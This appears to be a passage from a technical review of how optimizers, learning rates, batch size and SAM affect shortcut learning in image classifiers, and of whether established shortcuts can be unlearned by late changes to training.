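They scored each optimizer by its best accuracy on digits without the pixel at any point in training, which assumes one knows when to stop. They also tried training sets in which only 90% or 95% of the images had the pixel. All the optimizers then did almost perfectly on digits without it, but on digits with a misleading pixel, SGD was again better at low brightness and lost more accuracy as the brightness rose. Even in these training sets, no image had a misleading pixel, so the experiment doesn't cover training on bias-conflicting examples.

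Learning everything at once also hurt generalisation in tasks without a shortcut. In one, a linear network had to connect seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network learned the common rule and handled the other 35 pairings, but with the simplified Muon it memorised the training pairings. In another task, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. It generalised to a step size missing from its training data when trained with SGD, but not with Muon. This second result is fragile, because SGD also failed when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation (which rescales the activations) or added the fully connected layers that transformers usually have.

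### When Adam beats SGD

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about even learning. They study Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients still take sizeable steps. They prove that in a simplified problem with two useful inputs, gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only one of them. A version of Adam without momentum, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent boundary that uses both. Neither input is a shortcut, so the theorem is about using more of the available information.

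To test a shortcut, they trained two-layer networks on MNIST digits with a 2 × 2 pixel patch in the corner, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, then swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with Adam got 86% right and the one trained with SGD got 66.6%. A network that followed only the patch would have got 0%, so both used the digits to a large extent, but the SGD network relied more on the colour. Its answers also agreed with those of a linear model 95.5% of the time, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

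Adam did better on harder data too. On a task modelled on Qiu and colleagues', the core feature combined eight inputs and the shortcut was a single input. The researchers retrained the last layer to predict each feature and measured the correlation between its output and the feature:

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Correlation with the core feature | 0.51 | 0.87 |
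| Correlation with the shortcut | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The networks had similar training loss when compared, so training speed is unlikely to explain the gap. Networks trained with Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

The two papers' results conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Dragutinović and colleagues also tested Adam and found that it too could do worse than SGD when the pixel was faint, so the same optimizer can do better or worse than SGD depending on the data. In the task with the coloured patch, the shortcut covers four pixels, always in the same corner, and a single comparison of red with green separates the classes. To tell a zero from a one or a two, the network has to combine many pixels whose values vary from image to image. In the other task, the shortcut is one pixel among the hundred or so bright ones that make up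 a digit, and its position has to identify one of ten classes.

The tasks differ in other ways, including the type of network, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that strength is what matters. The brightness experiment is better evidence, because it reverses the ranking by changing only the shortcut.

Tuning may account for part of Adam's lead over SGD. That lead is about 19 points with the coloured patch, and changing SGD's learning rate alone made a bigger difference to Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST. Adam's lead is also hard to reconcile with the idea that flat minima protect against shortcuts, because Adam reached sharper minima than SGD in earlier work that Vasudeva and colleagues cite. They also cite work in which flatness failed to predict accuracy on shifted data, or was even associated with lower accuracy.

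Learning features more evenly therefore helps when ordinary training would favour the shortcut and neglect the core feature. When the core feature is already the stronger of the two, evening them out gives the shortcut more influence. In most standard test sets, ordinary training favours the shortcut, which may be why methods that even out learning tend to look good on them. A practitioner with an unfamiliar dataset may not know which feature training would favour. For example, a scanner mark in the corner of a medical image could be faint or bright compared with the signs of disease.

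Even in the favourable case, learning the core feature and the shortcut equally is not enough. If both contribute equally to the output, they cancel out on images where they disagree, so the network has to rely more on the core feature to get those images right. Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on digits stacked on pictures of cars and trucks, where the digit matched the label in 95% of cases. Adam raised accuracy on the worst group from 0.8% to 14.2%. Retraining the last layer of the same network on balanced data raised it to 84.7%, so before the retraining the network had already learned a good deal about the vehicles but still relied mostly on the digit.

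## Whether the shortcut is unlearned or only relied on less from early on

Nearly all the comparisons so far are between networks that have finished training. They show which optimizer produced a network that relies less on the shortcut, but not whether that network relied on it more earlier in training.

### Two experiments that could tell

Researchers could find out by tracking reliance and encoding throughout a single run to see whether either rises and then falls. They could also switch the method on late. They would train a network normally until it relies on the shortcut, copy it, and continue training both copies on the same data, one with the old settings and one with a larger learning rate, smaller batches or SAM. The copy with the old settings is needed because reliance can fall without any change of optimizer, as it did in Qiu and colleagues' idealized network and in the Colored-MNIST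 runs of Li, Gai and Zhang.

Choosing when to switch is hard. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that training may not divide into a shortcut phase and a core phase, because the two kinds of learning are entangled when λ is constant. It would be safer to time the switch by measured reliance on the shortcut than by a fixed number of steps.

Measuring reliance and encoding may not be enough to show whether a shortcut has been unlearned. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) propose also measuring whether the network's own last layer could still use what remains of the shortcut. They estimate the direction in the internal features that links the shortcut to each class, amplify whatever is left along it, and pass the result through the original last layer. Suppose the remaining colour component is 0.1 and the last layer gives it a weight of 2. The component adds 0.2 to the score,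 or 2 if amplified tenfold. If the weight were zero, amplifying the component would change nothing, although a probe would detect the colour equally well in both cases. On Waterbirds, CelebA and two other image datasets, Lu and Ji found that output measures, probes and their own test captured different things.

### Colour loses ground early in the run

The best time-course evidence comes from Barsbey and colleagues, who recorded attributions throughout training for a ResNet-18 at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.1, the network at first responded mainly to the shortcut, but this response declined as bias-conflicting examples came to dominate the loss. At 0.001, it did not decline. They report the same pattern on Colored MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Colored MNIST result is easier to interpret because CIFAR-10 has no labels showing which photographs conflict with a shortcut.

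Even there, attribution is an awkward tool, because a digit's colour and its shape occupy the same pixels. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also measured how selectively each neuron responds to one digit and to one colour. For digits, the measure is

$$\text{selectivity} = r\,\frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

Here m₁ is the neuron's average activation on the digit it responds to most, m₂ is its average activation on the other digits, and r is the share of the preferred digit's images on which the neuron is active. Selectivity for colour is measured in the same way. A neuron counts as favouring the class if it is more selective for digits than for colours.

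They then measured how many of the neurons that favoured the class at a given step still did so at the end of training, and did the same for colour. At the large learning rate, from about step 10 onwards, nearly all the neurons that favoured the class kept doing so, and in many cases all of them did. Neurons that favoured colour often switched.

By the end, 55.4% of neurons favoured the class in one network and 85.9% in the other. Barsbey and colleagues don't state clearly which figure belongs to which learning rate, but 55.4% probably belongs to 0.001 and 85.9% to 0.1. They plot the small rate first, the ranges of the two plots fit this reading, and the large-rate network was much more accurate on unbiased data.

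These final shares partly explain the low survival among colour-favouring neurons. If a neuron's final preference were unrelated to its earlier one, 85.9% of class-favouring neurons and 14.1% of colour-favouring ones would keep their preference at the large learning rate. But the shares don't explain why close to 100% of class-favouring neurons kept theirs. If half the neurons favour colour at some step and all the others keep favouring the class, 72% of the colour-favouring neurons must switch to reach the final shares. The survival figures are therefore good evidence of a reversal within one run.

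It is weaker evidence that the network stopped encoding colour. A neuron that averages 3 on sevens and 1 on other digits, and is active on 80% of sevens, has a digit selectivity of 0.4. If the same neuron averages 2 on red images and 1 on the rest, and is active on 90% of the red ones, its colour selectivity is 0.3. It counts as favouring the class, but it still responds twice as strongly to red images as to others. A neuron can also switch to favouring the class because its response to the digit grew, with no change in its response to colour. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, so 14.1% of them is still about 72, probably more than enough for a probe to tell ten colours apart.

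*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, the choice of optimizer affected where in the network the core feature was forgotten, while the dataset and architecture mattered more for where the shortcut was encoded. An optimizer might therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut by preserving more of the core feature without changing the shortcut itself, so lower reliance does not necessarily mean that the shortcut was unlearned.

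Barsbey and colleagues also plot both runs up to roughly 10,000 steps, although in the rescaled time τ = ηt this is only 10 at the small learning rate and 1,000 at the large one. The small-rate network might have reversed later, but their longer training runs count against this, since unbiased accuracy hardly changed after the network had fitted the training data.

### Resets in the first fifty steps

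Barsbey and colleagues also examined a single neuron at a learning rate of 0.1. Its use of colour rose over several steps, then dropped abruptly when a large gradient occurred. They call this a reset and compare it to a recurring lottery, in which parts of the network that rely too heavily on the shortcut repeatedly lose their progress.

If resets are common, they would be the most literal form of unlearning in any of this work. But the plotted example covers only 50 steps, so the shortcut was only a few dozen steps old and hardly established. With batches of 100 images and λ = 2.5%, the network had seen 5,000 images by then, a twelfth of its first pass through the data, and about 125 of them were conflicting.

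The example also comes from the small fully connected network, not the ResNet. That network's unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST changed by only about 3 points over the whole range of learning rates. If resets were the main reason large rates help, one would expect large rates to help this network more. The measurement also relies on attribution for a single neuron, which Barsbey and colleagues consider unreliable when two features overlap.

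They write that conflicting examples "presumably" cause the large gradients. This would be easy to check. About 11% of 100-image batches should contain five or more conflicting images, or five or six batches in a run of 50. If the resets coincide with these batches, the explanation is probably right. Researchers could also remove the conflicting images from those batches and rerun the steps from the same weights.

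### Most of the benefit arrives within two passes

In a separate experiment, Barsbey and colleagues varied how long the large learning rate lasts. They started training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.1, lowered it to 0.001 by step S, and compared the final accuracy with that of networks trained at 0.1 or 0.001 throughout. With S = 1,000 (two passes through the data at 500 steps each), the network already had nearly all the benefit of the large rate.

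This experiment used ordinary CIFAR-10 with no added shortcut, so its accuracy gain is relevant to shortcuts only if hidden ones explain it. A related experiment on Colored MNIST gives some direct evidence. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its starting value after step 1,000, or about 1.7 passes through the data, and higher starting rates still gave better unbiased accuracy. But runs that started with higher rates also had higher rates after the drop, such as 0.01 for a run that started at 0.1 and 0.0001 for one that started at 0.001, so the later phase could also have contributed.

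The CIFAR-10 networks kept their early advantage for the rest of training. They might have lost it, since networks in Li, Wei and Ma's experiment that had ignored the patch at a large learning rate learned it as soon as the rate fell.

*Where do large learning rates lead us* also finds that the initial learning rate has lasting effects. Moderately large initial rates led networks to learn a sparse set of features, concentrated on those most relevant to the task. When the initial rate was too small, learning was spread across all features at once. These results fit the early timing of the effect, but they are another case where the better optimizer setting made feature learning more selective, not more even.

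Together with the attribution curves, the schedule test suggests that a large learning rate changes the course of training while the shortcut is still forming. Even if a large rate early in training is enough, one introduced later might also reduce reliance on the shortcut. Nobody seems to have tested this by raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 and measuring the shortcut.

### Raising the rate after the shortcut is established

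Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, come closest to that experiment. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to some of the CIFAR-10 training images, in a position that depended on the class. The ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks they trained on these images came to rely on the box. They then fine-tuned these networks on images without boxes, at different learning rates.

After 100 epochs of fine-tuning at a large learning rate, the networks no longer responded to the box. At small or medium rates, they mostly responded to it as before, even though doing so did not help on the new data.

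A second experiment reserved only 2,500 images without boxes for fine-tuning, which is closer to what a practitioner might have. These are the results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. For the last column, the researchers kept the box but replaced the photograph with one from another class, so a high figure means the network followed the box.

| Training images with a box | Fine-tuning rate | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with a randomly placed box | Answers that followed the box |
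|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.001 | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 0.01 | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 90% | 0.001 | 64.7% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |

Here, the tenfold larger rate always left the network less dependent on the box, and by a wide margin when 90% of the original images had one. Lubana and colleagues ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100 and on photographs joined to pictures of clothing. In all 12 combinations of dataset and box share (or its equivalent), the larger rate gave higher accuracy when the cue was random, and in 11 of them fewer answers followed the cue. Most of the differences outside CIFAR-10 were modest. Starting the larger rate late therefore reduces reliance on an established shortcut, at least on data without that shortcut.

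At a still larger rate, the network became largely insensitive to the box, but its accuracy on images without the box was often poor. Lubana and colleagues left these figures out, explaining that such a large rate makes fine-tuning much like training from scratch. A network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 images reached only 47.5%, compared with about 75% in the upper rows of the table. So the large rate probably removed the shortcut by overwriting much of what the network had learned, including the core feature.

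To explain this, they measured accuracy along the straight line between the old weights θ and the new weights θ′, given by (1 − t)θ + tθ′ for t between 0 and 1. With small and medium learning rates, accuracy on images with boxes stayed high along the whole line. With a large rate it dipped in the middle, so the network had moved to a separate region of the loss surface. They conjecture that two networks must rely on different features if accuracy doesn't stay high along the line between them, and they prove a version of this for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

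They also used the idea to design a fine-tuning method that raises the loss along the line and pulls together the average internal features of images with and without boxes. For the networks trained with 60% boxes, it cut the share of answers that followed the box to 8.75%, about chance level, while accuracy without a box fell only from 75.7% to 74.1%. The method started from the same learning rate as the medium-rate runs, 0.01, so removing an established shortcut does not require a large learning rate. However, the method also trains on images with the box, which gives it information that plain fine-tuning lacks.

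### Why clean data are a different test

Removing the box from the training images means the shortcut no longer helps on any example, but no example contradicts it either. A neuron that responds only to the box is inactive on images without one, so its weights receive no gradient. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, every image whose colour conflicts with its label produces a gradient that weakens the link between colour and label.

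When Lubana and colleagues retrained only the last layer on clean images, in the 60% case 57.1% of answers still followed the box. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results from last-layer retraining on balanced data, in which the shortcut is present but uninformative. The results on clean data may therefore understate what a late change of optimizer could do where some examples conflict with the shortcut.

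Starting late may also give a different result from starting early. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features? (2026)* studies data deletion, which aims to make a trained network behave as though it had never seen certain examples. It proves that, in a small network, removing even a tiny group of examples can make retraining from scratch settle on a feature that the original network never learned. The deletion methods it analyses start from the original network and can miss that feature altogether. Changing the optimizer is a different intervention, but the same difficulty could arise. If the network trained at a small learning rate never learned the core feature, a late change would have to make it learn that feature as well as weaken the shortcut.

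Lubana and colleagues saw something similar when every training image had a box. Those networks had learned only the box and had to learn the photographs from scratch, so fine-tuning changed their behaviour even at a small learning rate.

### Small batches and SAM

The evidence on small batches comes from fully trained networks. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, found that smaller batches and larger learning rates both reduced reliance on shortcuts across several benchmarks. The learning-rate finding independently supports the other results on learning rates. Full-batch gradient descent did not reduce reliance and sometimes increased it. They prove that SGD suppresses dependence on the shortcut in linear models, and attribute this to implicit regularization, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the optimizer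 rather than an explicit penalty.

Their account and the one based on confident mistakes predict different effects of switching to small batches late in training. If gradient noise acts like a lasting penalty on the shortcut, small batches should start to weaken it whenever training switches to them, as long as the network still makes enough errors to produce noise. If the benefit depends on confident mistakes early in training, switching should help much less once the network has fitted the conflicting examples.

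Of the three methods, only SAM has a substantial literature on late starts, and all of it measures ordinary accuracy rather than reliance on a known shortcut. Zhou and colleagues also tested late switches to SAM in VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks, and from Adam to SAM in vision transformers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), found that using SAM for only about the last 10% of epochs clearly lowered test error. In their theoretical account, SAM's influence adds up over training, so a short period at the end can still have an effect.

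There is little reason to assume the accuracy gain would carry over. SAM often improves the encoding of both the shortcut and the core feature. In Moon and colleagues' model, starting SAM late would also miss the phase in which the weaker feature grows faster.

In the table, "not tested" means that no such experiment has turned up.

| Method | Fall in reliance during a run | Fall in encoding during a run | Effect on an established shortcut when started late |
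|---|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate | Yes, early in training | Partial evidence from neurons, no probe | Less reliance after fine-tuning on shortcut-free data; not tested on the original data |
| Small batches | Not tested; lower reliance at the end | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAM | Not tested; mixed results at the end | Not tested; often better encoding at the end | Not tested; ordinary accuracy improves |

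### When a late switch could still work

Gradient sizes suggest that the timing of the switch would matter a great deal. Suppose that a two-class network trained at a learning rate of 0.001 on data with λ = 2.5% has learned the shortcut but still gets the conflicting examples wrong. At the shortcut's balance point, those examples together contribute a gradient of magnitude 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.024, with respect to the score.

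Now suppose the network has gone on to memorise them, and the average loss is 0.00001. The average pull on the scores is then also about 0.00001, some 2,400 times weaker than at the balance point. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 makes up only a factor of 100, so the updates would still be about 24 times smaller than the small-rate network's updates at the balance point. This estimate ignores changes in how strongly the score responds to the weights, but the gap is large. Small batches would also do little at this stage, because the gradient noise has almost disappeared.

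SAM might be an exception, since it takes its gradient at a nearby point where the loss may still be appreciable. That could be why it can lower test error so late in training. It is unknown whether that gradient would weaken the shortcut or only make the memorised exceptions more secure.

Switching to the higher learning rate before the network memorises the conflicting examples is more promising, but it could also damage the core feature. With full batches, training is stable up to a sharpness of about 2,000 at a rate of 0.001, but only up to about 20 at a rate of 0.1. If the network's sharpness is well above 20 at the switch, the first large steps will badly overshoot and could destroy the core feature along with the shortcut, as the largest rate seems to have done in Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning. Raising the rate gradually and using balanced probes to test both features at each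 stage would show whether the shortcut can be weakened without that damage.
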